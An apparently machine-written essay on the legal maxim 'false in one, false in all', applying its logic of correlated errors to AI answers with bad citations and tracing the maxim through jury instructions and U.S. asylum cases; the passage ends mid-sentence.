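# Falsus in uno, corroborating detail and the AI answer with one bad citation

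## What one false statement can tell us about the others

People who depend on someone else's account can usually check only part of it. A juror cannot replay the accident a witness describes, and a reader seldom has time to look up every source in an AI system's answer. Suppose an answer makes a dozen claims, each with a citation, and the reader looks up one citation and finds that the paper does not exist. The reader now has to decide what to do with the other eleven claims. The options include rejecting the whole answer, removing only the claim with the bad citation, and many responses in between.

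Lawyers call the harshest of these responses *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). Under this maxim, which English courts were already using in the seventeenth century, a witness who is false in one thing may be disbelieved in everything.

People just as commonly make the opposite inference, that if the details they can check are right, the rest is probably right too. Police rely on it when they act on tips. In *Spinelli v. United States*, a 1969 U.S. Supreme Court case about a search warrant that rested partly on an informant's report, Justice Byron White wrote that an informant who is right about some things is "more probably right about other facts". White had doubts about how far this reasoning goes, but the Court has kept it. In *Illinois v. Gates*, from 1983, the Court treated independent police work that confirms a tip's details as "of significant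 value".

The maxim and its mirror image both assume that statements from one source tend to be true together or false together. The strength of this tendency varies, and most of the difficulty is in judging how strong it is.

### Some terms from the courtroom

Credibility is how far a source's statements deserve belief, as judged by whoever must decide, which in a jury trial is the jury. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, lets jurors consider the witness's chance to see or hear the events, memory, manner, bias and any interest in the outcome. They may also consider whether other evidence contradicts the testimony and how reasonable the testimony is in light of that evidence. Only some of these factors concern honesty, so an honest witness who stood too far away has little credibility on the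 colour of a traffic light.

A witness can therefore make a false statement without lying. *People v. Soto* quotes an Iowa decision that false testimony on a material fact may come from an honest mistake, a weak memory or a failure to understand the subject, none of which counts against the witness's honesty. In legal terms, a lie must also be willful. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for perjury trials, *24.14 Perjury—Testimony (18 U.S.C. § 1621)*, a defendant acted willfully if he or she acted deliberately and knew that the testimony was false.

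The same instruction defines testimony as material if it had a natural tendency to influence the proceeding, or was capable of influencing it. In a trial over a collision, a lie about who ran the red light is material, but a lie about the witness's age almost certainly is not.

Corroboration is support for a statement from evidence that does not depend on the same source. Under the perjury instruction, one witness's word is not enough to prove that the defendant's testimony was false. Prosecutors also need a second witness or other supporting evidence, though this extra evidence need not be convincing by itself. Someone reading an AI answer can corroborate that a cited paper exists by finding it in a library catalogue, but not by asking the same chatbot the same question again.

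Courts have limited the maxim. In *State v. Henderson*, an 1898 Minnesota case, the trial judge had in substance told jurors that they could disregard all the evidence of a witness who testified falsely to "any matter". The higher court held that this was an error because the maxim covers only knowing and willful falsehood on a material matter. Even then, it said, jurors should not reject the parts of the testimony that other credible evidence corroborates.

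### Three kinds of bad citation

A bad citation is one that fails when someone checks it. People who write about AI often call all such failures "hallucinations". *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of chatbots on medical questions, treats that word as covering several distinct problems, and it matters which one a reader has found.

A fabricated citation points to a source that does not exist, but it seldom looks strange because each part looks correct on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes references that pair a real venue, such as the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, with a title that appears in no index. Others combine surnames from the right field into a list of authors who never wrote a paper together.

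A corrupted citation points to a real source but gets its details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found that AI systems confused sibling journals, attributing a paper from the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* to *JCO Oncology Practice*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, reports hybrid references that combine a real title with wrong or invented authors, venue or year.

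An unsupported citation is an accurate reference to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) ranks this highest of its three levels of complexity and severity, and lists misattributed findings and selective quotation as forms of it. For example, an answer might claim that a drug prevents strokes and accurately cite a real trial that measured only blood pressure.

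A reference with enough wrong details no longer identifies any paper, so the line between corrupted and fabricated citations can blur. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting such errors, calls a corruption minor if the altered reference still identifies the underlying paper, and major if the changes turn it into a plausible paper that does not exist. By the definitions used here, a major corruption produces a fabricated citation.

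The three kinds also take different amounts of work to detect. A title search will often expose a fabricated citation in a minute. To catch a corrupted one, the reader must compare the authors, year and venue with the published record, and to catch an unsupported one, the reader must read the source. So a reader who reports that a citation "checked out" may have confirmed only that a paper with that title exists.

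Citation errors predate AI. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, notes that early studies of academic publishing found wrong names, wrong years and sources that did not exist. It also cites an estimate that authors copy a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without consulting the originals. According to the paper, these errors now arise in a different way.

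An AI system that answers questions in prose is normally built around a large language model, a program that composes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such a model can cite from memory, meaning from patterns it learned in training. References follow a rigid template, and *GhostCite* argues that this makes them easy to imitate, because the model can fill in the template whether or not a matching paper exists.

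Many systems can also search the web and cite from the pages they retrieve, but a model with a search tool may still rely on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three search-enabled models for the reference details of 931 papers. One of the models, GPT-5, skipped the search for 12.2% of the highly cited papers. Across the three models, 92.7% of the details were correct for highly cited papers, compared with 65.0% for recent ones. Models can also invent details after a successful search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models made up 3–13% of their web addresses even when they had real search results. Retrieval also adds an error of its own, in which the model picks up the record of the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore count a value that belongs to another paper separately from a value that has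 no source.

### The arithmetic of one check

Two numbers determine how one check should change a reader's belief. The base error rate, m, is the share of a source's statements that are false, before anyone has checked any of them. The error correlation, r, measures how strongly one false statement from a source predicts that another is false, and in the cases here it runs from 0 to 1. It is the ordinary statistical correlation between whether one statement is false and whether another is.

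*Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021), a mathematical paper on yes/no variables that share one rate, gives the chance that both statements are false. In the present notation it is

m² + r·m(1 − m).

The m² is the chance of two errors if errors were independent of each other, and the other term is the surplus that comes from their going together. To find the chance that the second statement is false once the first has proved false, divide by m, the chance that the first is false:

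chance of a second error after a failed check = m + r(1 − m).

If the first statement has proved true, the cases that remain with a false second statement have a chance of m − m² − r·m(1 − m), which equals m(1 − m)(1 − r). Dividing by 1 − m, the chance that the first statement is true, gives

chance of an error after a passed check = m(1 − r).

If r is 1, a single failed check makes the next statement certain to be false, whatever m was, which is the maxim taken literally. If r is 0, the chance stays at m. A reader who strikes out the bad claim and judges each of the others as if nothing had happened is assuming this. But an r of 1 also means that one true statement would guarantee all the rest, and hardly anyone believes that of a witness. Because the same r appears in both formulas, anyone who relies on the maxim must also accept, to some degree, that one true statement makes the others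 more likely to be true.

An example with invented numbers shows how r arises. Suppose that four in five sources are careful and 2% of their statements are false, while the rest are careless and 30% of their statements are false. Errors occur at random within each group, and the reader cannot tell which kind of source they are reading. We can then count the errors when 1,000 such sources make two statements each.

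| | Sources | First statement false | Of these, second also false | First statement true | Of these, second false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 16 | 0.32 | 784 | 15.68 |
| Careless | 200 | 60 | 18 | 140 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 76 | 18.32 | 924 | 57.68 |

Before any check, the chance that a statement is false is 76 in 1,000, so m is 7.6%. If the first statement is false, the source is one of the 76 in the third column, 60 of which are careless. The chance that its second statement is also false is 18.32 / 76, or about 24%. If the first statement is true, the source is one of the other 924, most of which are careful, and the chance that its second statement is false is 57.68 / 924, or about 6.2%.

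The formula for a failed check gives the correlation, r. Since 0.241 = 0.076 + r × 0.924, r is 0.165 / 0.924, or about 0.18. With that value, the formula for a passed check gives 0.076 × (1 − 0.18), which is again about 6.2%.

A failed check raised the chance of error by more than 16 percentage points, while a passed one lowered it by less than one and a half. Failure adds r(1 − m) and success subtracts r·m, so the ratio between them is (1 − m)/m, about 12 here, whatever the value of r. A correct statement does little to distinguish careful sources from careless ones because both usually produce one (98% of the time for the careful, 70% for the careless). An error is fifteen times as common from a careless source as from a careful one. In this example, it takes eight correct statements in a row after the one error to bring the chance back to roughly where it began. If a source is wrong more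 than half the time, the pattern reverses, and a passed check changes the estimate more than a failed one.

A 24% chance of another error is still far from certainty. The next statement from this source is true about three times in four, so a reader who throws everything out loses a lot of good material. A reader who carries on as before underestimates the chance of another error, treating it as 7.6% instead of 24%. For the maxim to be close to true, the bad sources would have to be much worse. If one source in five made only false statements and the others stayed at 2%, r would be about 0.91, and one error would put the chance of another at about 93%. The maxim therefore suits a mix of honest witnesses and total frauds much better than it suits witnesses who are mostly competent and sometimes sloppy.

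The formula assumes that the checked and unchecked statements have the same base error rate, but in an AI answer a citation and the claim it accompanies may not. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023), a statistical paper on clinical trial design, gives the version for unequal rates, which also limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose 10% of a system's citations are bad but only 2% of its claims are false. Then r between the two cannot exceed about 0.43. Even if every false claim came with a bad citation, at least four out of five bad citations would still accompany a true claim, so the literal maxim cannot hold at these rates.

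The other complication is that a check can itself be wrong, so a failed check is worth confirming before calling a citation bad. *Testing Our Foundations* found that the most frequent apparent errors in one part of its analysis were mismatches between the publisher's database and the printed reference. Often the printed reference was correct and the database had garbled a special character in an author's name. In the example above, if a checking tool wrongly rejected one correct citation in twenty, a failed check would put the chance of another error at about 17%, not 24%.

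### Where the correlation comes from

In the example, r came entirely from differences between sources. A reader who finds a real error has more to go on, because different errors point to different causes. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is not willfully false in the legal sense, but one wrong reading is excellent evidence against all the others, because the same fault produces them all. A witness who lies about where he spent the evening to hide an affair has lied willfully, and perhaps on a material point. His account of the car he saw on the way home may still be accurate, because his motive for lying does not extend to the car. So a lie does not always cast doubt on more of a source's other statements than an honest error does, although courts have had reasons for treating lies more severely.

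The same contrast appears within a single AI reference. Rao and Callison-Burch found two patterns of failure in the references they studied. In one, the model had in effect substituted a different entry, so the author, title and venue were all wrong. In the other, one detail was wrong, often a number, and the rest was sound. A wrong author should therefore make a reader much more suspicious of the whole reference than a wrong page number should. Whether that suspicion should extend to the claim the reference supports, and to the other eleven, depends on how much of the answer the same process produced. Before one statement from a witness, an asylum seeker, an informant or a chatbot can count for or against the others, we need to know what raises r and what we can infer from the error about its cause.

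## The "false in one, false in all" jury instruction

Trial judges faced the question of what one falsehood predicts about the rest of a witness's testimony long before anyone described it as a correlation. They answered it with a sentence or two of jury instruction based on the maxim "false in one, false in all." Since the seventeenth century, courts have changed that instruction from an order into advice, and many have stopped giving it.

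### From an order to a suggestion

Historians have traced the maxim in English courts to the treason trials of the late Stuart period, when the informer Titus Oates sent Catholics to their deaths over an invented plot against Charles II. According to George Fisher's *The jury's rise as lie detector* (1997), the rule was at first mandatory, so jurors who found that a witness had sworn falsely had to disregard everything he said. Fisher's wider history suggests why. Early criminal courts relied for public confidence on the oath, which people believed had a divine power to compel the truth. If the oath made testimony believable, jurors had little reason to believe a witness who had broken it. The law also tried to keep one oath from contradicting another. People accused of felonies could not call sworn witnesses until about 1700, and could not testify under oath themselves until the second half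 of the nineteenth century.

In *Kinard v. United States* (1980), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals gives a more technical origin. At common law a felony conviction barred a person from testifying, and perjury was a felony. Jurors who caught a witness committing perjury therefore had to treat him as if a court had already convicted him.

*Rex v. Teal* tested that reasoning in 1809. The Crown alleged that Teal and others had conspired to accuse a man falsely of fathering Hannah Stringer's illegitimate child. It dropped the charge against Stringer, a co-defendant, and called her as a witness. She swore that Teal was the father and that he had persuaded her to swear falsely against the other man. After the jury convicted, Teal's lawyer argued that the court should never have heard her, because a confessed perjurer was no better than a convicted one. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice,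 replied that someone who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel the obligation of an oath later. Her perjury gave jurors good reason to disbelieve her entirely if they saw fit, but it did not entitle a judge to keep her evidence from them. A strict rule would have protected Teal by excluding Stringer for the false oath he had persuaded her to swear.

American courts at first sounded stricter. In 1815 a federal court in Massachusetts heard *The Betsy*, a case about the ownership of a captured cargo. The firm Maury and Co. had sworn that it owned the whole cargo, but later proof showed that it owned half. The judge would ordinarily have found this proof entirely satisfactory, and hesitated only because the first papers were fraudulent. He called the maxim one of "sound morals, as well as of distributive justice". Seven years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Santissima Trinidad*,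 Justice Joseph Story wrote that courts were bound to apply the maxim when a party testified falsely about something he could not be mistaken about, such as the country of his birth. Even Story's strict version covered only falsehoods that were almost certainly deliberate.

The North Carolina Supreme Court held both views within about a generation. The earlier case was a capital case that depended on the testimony of one woman, whose account had changed since the first trial. The trial judge told jurors that they could reject the parts of her testimony they disbelieved and act on the rest, and the supreme court ordered a new trial. One of its judges reasoned that jurors who are satisfied that a witness is corrupt must disregard all her testimony, even if they believe some of it.

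In 1855 the same court decided that lawyers had misunderstood that ruling. Fisher's research contradicts the court's claim that no English report or treatise contained a mandatory rule, but the court's practical arguments were better. Jurors could convict on the word of a confessed murderer, so it made little sense to exclude a witness who confessed to a false oath. The rule also required jurors to break off the prisoner's trial and try the witness for perjury. If all twelve thought the witness guilty, they would disbelieve him without any rule, and if one did not, there was no unanimous finding of perjury to trigger the rule. Jurors convinced that a witness had lied at a first hearing and told the truth at a second would have to throw out the truth because of the earlier lie. The court left jurors to apply the maxim "according to their own judgment" (quoted in Schupack, 2021, *The Liar's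 Mark*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*).

The Mississippi Supreme Court did the same in 1878, in *Finley v. Hunt*. The trial judge had told jurors that a witness who testified falsely on one material matter was "not entitled to credit" on any other. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and called the maxim "only an advisory suggestion". It said jurors should view such a witness with suspicion, as they would an accomplice, but may believe the testimony and base a verdict on it.

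New York changed more slowly. An 1869 opinion in *The People v. Evans* still described a rule under which jurors "shall pronounce him false in his whole testimony". In 1875 the judge in *Koehucke v. Ross* held that jurors were not bound to disregard a plaintiff's testimony unless it was willfully and corruptly false on a material issue, which implies that they were bound if it was.

The 1855 North Carolina judges thought the strict rule persisted because lawyers had borrowed it from courts that sat without juries, such as the church courts and the admiralty courts, which hear shipping cases. Story was deciding an admiralty case, and as late as 1910 the admiralty judge in *The Helen W. Martin* held that the maxim "must be applied" to a witness whom two disinterested ship's officers had contradicted. The strict rule probably does less harm in courts without juries, because a judge who decides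 the facts alone applies the maxim after weighing the witness, while a mandatory instruction binds jurors before they have finished doing so.

### What a deliberate lie can prove

The traditional defence of the maxim comes from Thomas Starkie's 1826 treatise on evidence, which Schupack quotes. Starkie wrote that we presume a witness tells the truth, but that this presumption "ceases as soon as it manifestly appears that he is capable of perjury".

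A modern defender could put this more strongly. An honest mistake usually has a local cause, such as bad light or a forgotten date, that may not affect the witness's next answer. A witness who lies under oath knew the truth, had promised to tell it and risked prosecution by lying. Whatever led him to lie, perhaps loyalty to one side or indifference to the oath, is still there when the lawyer asks about something else. Because a competent liar tells the truth wherever someone can check, the accurate parts of his story are less reassuring about the rest than they would be from an honest witness.

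The argument has some force, but how much depends on why the witness lied. At the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, Detective Mark Fuhrman denied under oath having used a racial slur in the previous ten years, and recordings proved that he had. Judge Lance Ito told the jurors that a witness who is willfully false in one material part of his testimony "is to be distrusted in others". Fuhrman had also reported finding a bloody glove at Simpson's house. If he lied only to avoid disgrace, the lie gives us little reason to doubt his account of the glove. If he lied to protect the prosecution's case, or if the hostility he was hiding gave him a motive to frame Simpson, we have much more reason to doubt it. The jurors had to make that judgment, though the instruction did not mention it.

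Schupack disputes the defence's assumption that honesty is a stable trait. A liar may come to take the oath seriously, and an otherwise truthful person may lie when the stakes are high enough. Many psychologists hold that honesty depends heavily on the situation. Schupack argues only that the law has assumed that honesty is stable without evidence, not that these psychologists are right. He adds that even philosophers who believe in stable virtues do not think most people have acquired them, so one dishonest act reveals little about anyone's lasting character.

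This is a strong reply to Starkie, who sorted witnesses into those who lie and those who do not, but a weaker one to the argument from motive. When a witness gives two answers on the same afternoon, with the same interest in the verdict, the situation is much the same for both. If honesty varies with the situation, a lie told ten minutes ago may therefore count for a lot, even though one told ten years ago should count for less.

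Under Rule 609(a)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American federal judges must admit evidence of a witness's past conviction for a crime that involved a dishonest act or false statement. Schupack thinks the rule relies on the same assumption as *falsus in uno*, which most courts now hold in low regard. He suspects that the rule's real basis is forfeiture, meaning that a proven liar has lost the right to be believed. A court might defend forfeiture as a punishment or a deterrent, and the phrase "distributive justice" in *The Betsy* seems to express a similar idea. But forfeiture is no reason to think that the liar's next statement is false.

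Over time, courts limited the maxim to willful and material falsehoods, and some exempted testimony that other evidence corroborated. The first two limits restrict the maxim to errors that predict more errors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one witness in ten is a partisan who will lie whenever it helps their side, and the other nine are basically honest.

- **An innocent mistake.** Both groups forget and misjudge about equally often. Learning that a witness made a mistake leaves the chance that he is a partisan at 10%.
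- **A lie on a side issue.** Half of the partisans tell one, and so do 10% of the honest witnesses, perhaps to hide an affair or a drinking habit. The chance that the liar is a partisan rises to about 36%.
- **A lie on a material issue.** Half of the partisans tell one, but only 1% of the honest witnesses do. The chance rises to about 85%.

Even 85% is only the chance that the witness is a partisan, not the chance that his next statement is false, since partisans also tell the truth about many things.

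Limiting the instruction to willful falsehoods works on average, but it can exclude honest errors that give jurors strong reason to doubt a witness. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Jesse Simons* (2020), a taxi driver testified that he had wrestled with a robber for forty minutes and that knives could not cut his skin, which he called a "family thing". The judges saw confusion but no sign of deceit in this testimony, so the maxim did not apply. Yet a man's honest belief that knives cannot cut him is surely a better reason to doubt his account of a knife fight than many lies would be. The jurors seem to have agreed, since they acquitted Simons of armed robbery, which depended on the driver's testimony, but convicted him of unlawfully possessing a knife, which a police officer had seen him drop.

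Corroboration gives jurors a separate reason to believe a particular statement, without changing what they can infer about the witness from the lie. Suppose that, after a lie, they think another of the witness's statements is 60% likely to be false. A second, independent witness then confirms it. If the second witness would confirm a true statement nine times in ten and a false one once in ten, the chance that the statement is false drops to about 14%. The mandatory rule required jurors to disregard the statement anyway, which meant disregarding the second witness's evidence as well.

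### Wigmore's objections

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, thought even the limited version was "in itself worthless". *Kinard* reprints his attack, which contains several arguments, some better than others.

Wigmore begins by calling the mild form a truism. It contains "a kernel of truth which no one needs to be told", that people who lie once may lie again. Jurors surely know this, but it is less clear that they know how much weight to give it, and Fisher notes that there is little evidence that ordinary people do much better than chance at telling truth from lies. A proven lie is better evidence than a witness's demeanor, so a reminder to use it could in principle help. But the usual instruction gives jurors no guidance on how much a lie should count or what to ask about its motive. Wigmore's description is fair for the instruction as courts have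 actually worded it.

Wigmore calls the mandatory form "absolutely false as a maxim of life". Taken literally, it requires the error correlation of 1 described earlier, and Hannah Stringer's case is enough to refute it as a universal rule. A careful defender needs only the claim that a material lie makes another more likely, which Wigmore's argument does not undermine.

He also objects that the instruction is unnecessary, because it "merely tells the jury what they may do in any event". The District of Columbia judges agreed. Under standard instructions, jurors are already the sole judges of credibility and may believe all, part or none of any witness's testimony.

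His last complaint is that the instruction does harm, partly because people misunderstand it. Even an instruction that adds nothing can do harm if jurors read more into the judge's words than they say, and *Kinard* quotes two explanations of how this could happen. A 1949 legal annotation observed that the instruction looks like an exception to a rule, so jurors told that they "may" disregard a witness who lied deliberately could conclude that they are not allowed to disregard one who did not. The Nebraska Supreme Court worried that jurors would try to work out which witness the judge had in mind, and would then treat the judge's supposed opinion as evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how often jurors react this way.

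Wigmore also objected that lawyers used the instruction as a "mere instrument for obtaining new trials" over trivial points. The older cases partly support him. In *Finley*, the parties had to retry the case even though the Mississippi court thought the evidence might have supported a verdict for either side. But the instruction there had misstated the law on a point that could have decided the case. Lawyers lost most of the incentive to appeal over the instruction once appeal courts let trial judges choose whether to give it. Simons's lawyer, who never asked for the instruction at trial, appealed solely because it was not given, and lost.

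Wigmore's passage omits what may be the most serious objection to the maxim, that it can serve prejudice. Schupack cites work by Denise Johnson, who argued that courts had used it to make exaggerated fears about false rape accusations look respectable. When jurors may disbelieve all of a witness's testimony but don't have to, they can apply the maxim to witnesses they already distrust and forgive the same lie in others. Making the maxim optional meant that jurors no longer had to reject the true testimony of a witness who had lied about something else, but it may have made this selective use worse.

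### The instructions today

In *Kinard*, a store detective saw Jerome Kinard put what looked like sheets into a bag and walk past the tills, and another officer stopped him near the exit. At trial, one officer denied discussing the case with his colleague, but the colleague said they had discussed it. Kinard's lawyer asked for the instruction, and the judge refused. The appeal court upheld the conviction because the lawyer had been free to argue the discrepancy to the jury. It also told the District's local judges to stop giving the instruction. The instruction might not have helped Kinard anyway, because his only witness, an aunt, testified that she had given him two sheets to exchange, but the officers had found four.

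The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, had already gone nearly as far. In *United States v. Richard Taglianetti* (1972), an extortion case, it found no error in a trial judge's refusal to give the instruction, which it said "has long been rejected". The judge had given a general instruction on credibility and a separate one on witnesses with felony convictions, and the court found these sufficient.

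Other courts still offer the instruction. The Third Circuit's *Final Instructions*, which provides model instructions for federal criminal trials in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, includes one headed "False in One, False in All". New Jersey's state courts have their own versions, one for civil trials (*False in One*, 1998) and one for criminal trials (*False in One*, 2013).

| Instruction | Which falsehoods count | What jurors may then do |
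|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia, before 1980 | Willful, on a material fact about which the witness could not reasonably be mistaken | Disregard all or part of the testimony, or accept what they find worthy of belief |
| Third Circuit, criminal | Knowing, on any important matter | Distrust the testimony on other matters, then reject all of it or accept the parts they believe |
| New Jersey, civil (first sample) | A deliberate lie on a fact significant to the decision | Reject all of the testimony, or believe some of it |
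| New Jersey, criminal | Willful or knowing, on material facts, with intent to deceive the jurors | Give the testimony whatever weight they think it deserves, believing some or disregarding all |

Only the District of Columbia's old instruction helped jurors decide whether a falsehood was willful, by telling them to ask whether the witness could have been mistaken. The Third Circuit's is the only one that states the inference that a lie on one matter may justify distrust on others. New Jersey's criminal instruction restates a power that jurors always have, so it is the clearest example of what Wigmore called superfluous. New Jersey also tells judges in civil trials not to use the words "false in one, false in all". That seems sensible, because the phrase states a mandatory rule that the instruction no longer contains.

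None of the four modern texts mentions corroboration. Jurors in the 1898 Minnesota case described earlier should have been told not to reject testimony because of a witness's lie if other credible evidence supported that testimony. Jurors today can still work this out themselves, and general instructions on credibility usually tell them to consider whether other evidence supports a witness. Still, of the limits on the rule, this one would most directly stop them from discarding true testimony.

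The Third Circuit's commentary shows that federal courts disagree about the instruction. The Fourth Circuit disfavours it, and the First Circuit has called the maxim "longstanding but overstated", while the Ninth Circuit has treated it as long-settled law. In Washington, D.C., local judges have not been allowed to give the instruction since *Kinard*, but federal trial judges still may. Antonin Scalia, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote that rule for the federal appeals court in *Parker v. United States* (1986), though he acknowledged the frequent criticism that the instruction is superfluous and potentially confusing. The Third Circuit also lets judges refuse to give it if their other instructions on credibility are thorough.

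The mandatory form of the instruction has almost vanished from jury trials. The optional form has lost prestige and most of its force, but trial judges in several places can still read it to a jury. The Third Circuit kept its version when it revised other instructions in the same chapter in April 2024, and the New Jersey judges in *Simons* treated their state's version as good law, to be given where a witness has deliberately tried to mislead. Critics sometimes describe the maxim as dead. Schupack, writing in 2021, refers to its "widespread discarding", and Judge Richard Posner approvingly quoted Wigmore's phrase "primitive psychology" in an asylum case, *Kadia v. Gonzales*.

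### Requiring outside support

A middle position between the mandatory rule and complete freedom lets jurors believe a witness caught lying, but only with support from elsewhere. Georgia kept the mandatory rule in a statute with this kind of exception, which required jurors to disregard a witness who had knowingly sworn falsely unless circumstances or other untainted evidence corroborated the testimony. By 1980, according to *Kinard*, Georgia was the only American state that still applied the mandatory rule.

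Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a narrower version in a 1998 decision, BGHSt 44, 153, for criminal trials in which one person's accusation stands against the defendant's denial. If part of the accusation proves untrue, the trial judges must normally identify weighty reasons outside the accuser's testimony before they believe the rest. An appeal court can check whether they did so because German trial judges write down their reasons, which American jurors do not.

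The middle position suits criminal trials because of their high standard of proof. Suppose an accuser's remaining statements are 70% likely to be true after a proven lie. That is far too low for a criminal conviction, though it would be enough in an ordinary American civil case, where the more probable account wins. But the position disadvantages victims of crimes that leave no other evidence, including many sexual offences. If an accuser lies out of shame about having been drinking, a real assault may go unpunished. The German requirement applies only "normally", which leaves judges some room to consider why the accuser lied.

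The Supreme Court of India, by contrast, has repeatedly refused to treat the maxim as a rule of law, regarding it as at most a caution. It requires judges to separate the true parts of a witness's evidence from the false, because witnesses often add false details to accounts that are mostly true. As in the earlier example, if truthful witnesses exaggerate nearly as often as dishonest ones, an exaggeration is only weak evidence that a witness is dishonest. The same falsehood can therefore be strong evidence in one court and weak evidence in another, depending on how common it is among otherwise truthful witnesses.

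Whichever rule a court follows, rejecting a statement does not establish its opposite. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, made this point in *United States v. Edwards* (2009). Suppose the only witness to a collision says that the light was green, and jurors decide that he was looking at his phone. They now have no evidence about the light, and a plaintiff who must prove it was red still has to do so. If they decide instead that he saw the light clearly and lied about its colour, it probably was not green. But they need some reason to believe he saw it other than the testimony they have just rejected.

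## Asylum hearings, where the maxim survives

Some American immigration judges still use the maxim in asylum hearings, and the federal appeals courts disagree about whether they should. These judges decide claims without a jury, and the applicant is often the only witness, whereas a jury that disbelieves one witness can usually rely on others.

To win asylum, an applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Proof of past persecution creates a presumption that the fear is well founded, so a case may depend on what happened in a police cell years earlier. An applicant who loses before the immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, and then to a federal appeals court. That court asks whether it was reasonable to disbelieve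 the applicant, not whether it was correct. The Ninth Circuit (2026) still applied this deferential test in July 2026, when it denied a Chinese couple's petition.

### One witness and few documents

Police who beat a prisoner will not testify about it at the prisoner's asylum hearing. *Li v. Holder* (Bea, 2013), a Ninth Circuit case about a Chinese asylum seeker, explains that an applicant may therefore win on testimony alone if it is credible. In dissent, Judge Morgan Christen added that people fleeing persecution cannot always collect documents before they leave. She also pointed to long delays. Immigration court cases took an average of 580 days in 2013, not counting appeals.

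At the hearing, the judge can compare the applicant's testimony, often given through an interpreter, with the application form and notes of an earlier interview. Felix Siewe, an applicant from Cameroon, blamed an interpreter for some of his discrepancies and said he had shortened his written account to save on translation. Henry Kadia, also from Cameroon, had no lawyer at his hearing and later asked to present evidence that post-traumatic stress explained some of the discrepancies in his case.

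A judge must grant or deny an asylum claim as a whole. If the claim depends entirely on the applicant's word, doubt about the applicant affects all the evidence, so the maxim is more useful here than in an ordinary trial. It also does more harm when it is wrong, because the judge may send a truthful applicant back to be tortured.

Judges also have little time. In *Kadia v. Gonzales*, Posner (2007) wrote of an "avalanche" of claims and cited a report that one Board member had decided more than 50 cases in a day, or nearly one every ten minutes. A rule that lets a judge stop at the first proven falsehood must be tempting under that pressure.

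### The contradictions in *Kadia*

Kadia testified that he had supported parties seeking the peaceful secession of southern Cameroon, and that the authorities had repeatedly arrested, beaten and tortured him for it. The immigration judge disbelieved him and the Board agreed. Because the judge had set out his reasons in detail, Posner could examine them one by one.

| What the immigration judge found suspicious | Posner's answer |
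|---|---|
| Kadia testified to an arrest on 8 January 2000 over a demonstration he had not joined. His written statement gave 28 January and a demonstration he had joined. | This was an innocent mistake about events more than four years old. |
| He testified that he had to sign a promise not to demonstrate again before his release. His statement said the release was "on condition". | The promise was the condition. |
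| A supporter signed a letter as "Coordinator" and an affidavit as "Deponent Coordinator". | A deponent is someone who swears an affidavit. |
| The affidavit and Kadia's statement both spelled "diehard" as "die heart", so he might have forged the affidavit. | The spelling is a common variant in Cameroon. |
| His statement described burning rubber on his back, but his testimony at first did not. | The judge asked whether his captors had punched or kicked him, then changed the subject. |

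Posner's answer about the date is the least convincing. After four years, someone could confuse the 8th with the 28th, but Kadia also gave conflicting accounts of whether he had joined the demonstration that led to his arrest, which seems harder to forget. Still, a man who had been arrested several times might confuse one arrest with another.

When two documents share a rare spelling error, one person probably wrote both, but only if the error is rare among the people who could have written them. The immigration judge seems to have assessed its rarity by American spelling, but Kadia belonged to Cameroon's English-speaking minority.

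The judge had concluded that Kadia's testimony was either exaggerated to help his claim or completely untrue, and thought it made no difference which. Posner called the difference "vital". If the police had arrested Kadia three times instead of six, and beaten him without burning him, he might still have good reason to fear going back.

This is why Posner accused the judge of applying, in effect, a "discredited doctrine". The judge had treated innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations as if they were material lies. Posner wrote that anyone who has tried a case knows that witnesses fumble and exaggerate, and that few trials would reach a judgment if every lapse justified disbelieving all of a witness's testimony.

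Posner accepted that some errors discredit a witness. He wanted judges to separate innocent mistakes from slips that show the witness "is a liar or his memory completely unreliable", whether or not the slips concern the core of the testimony. This test is in one way harsher than the limited form of the maxim, which covers only willful and material falsehoods. It can also count a revealing lie about a minor matter, or an honest witness's completely unreliable memory, against the witness.

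Posner did not find that Kadia had told the truth. Other inconsistencies, which he did not list, might have justified disbelief. But he could not tell what the judge would have decided without the mistakes, so the court ordered a new hearing.

### A backdated letter

The Second Circuit's *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), decided six months earlier, involved much stronger evidence of fabrication. Siewe said that he had managed an opposition candidate's campaign in Cameroon's 2002 elections, and that the police had jailed and tortured him to keep him quiet about fraud. To prove his appointment, he submitted a letter dated 5 June that gave the election date as 30 June. But the government had scheduled the election for 23 June and did not announce the postponement until after the polls had opened that day, so someone had almost certainly backdated the letter.

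Poor memory cannot explain a letter like that. Siewe also submitted a photocopied arrest warrant that listed him as having five children, although he had testified that he had two. The court upheld the decision to disbelieve him.

In a passage that Bea later quoted, the Second Circuit reasoned that asylum applicants often have little corroborating evidence and that their credibility is almost always crucial. A single false document attributable to the applicant may therefore "infect the balance" of the uncorroborated or unauthenticated evidence. The court's broadest statement, which it repeated in *Sai Hua Liu v. Gonzales*, was that a finding of fraud affects all evidence whose force relies "in any part" on the applicant's credibility. This includes documents as well as testimony, such as a photocopied warrant that only the applicant can vouch for.

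The court also set limits, which a Justice Department publication on immigration law sorts into five categories:

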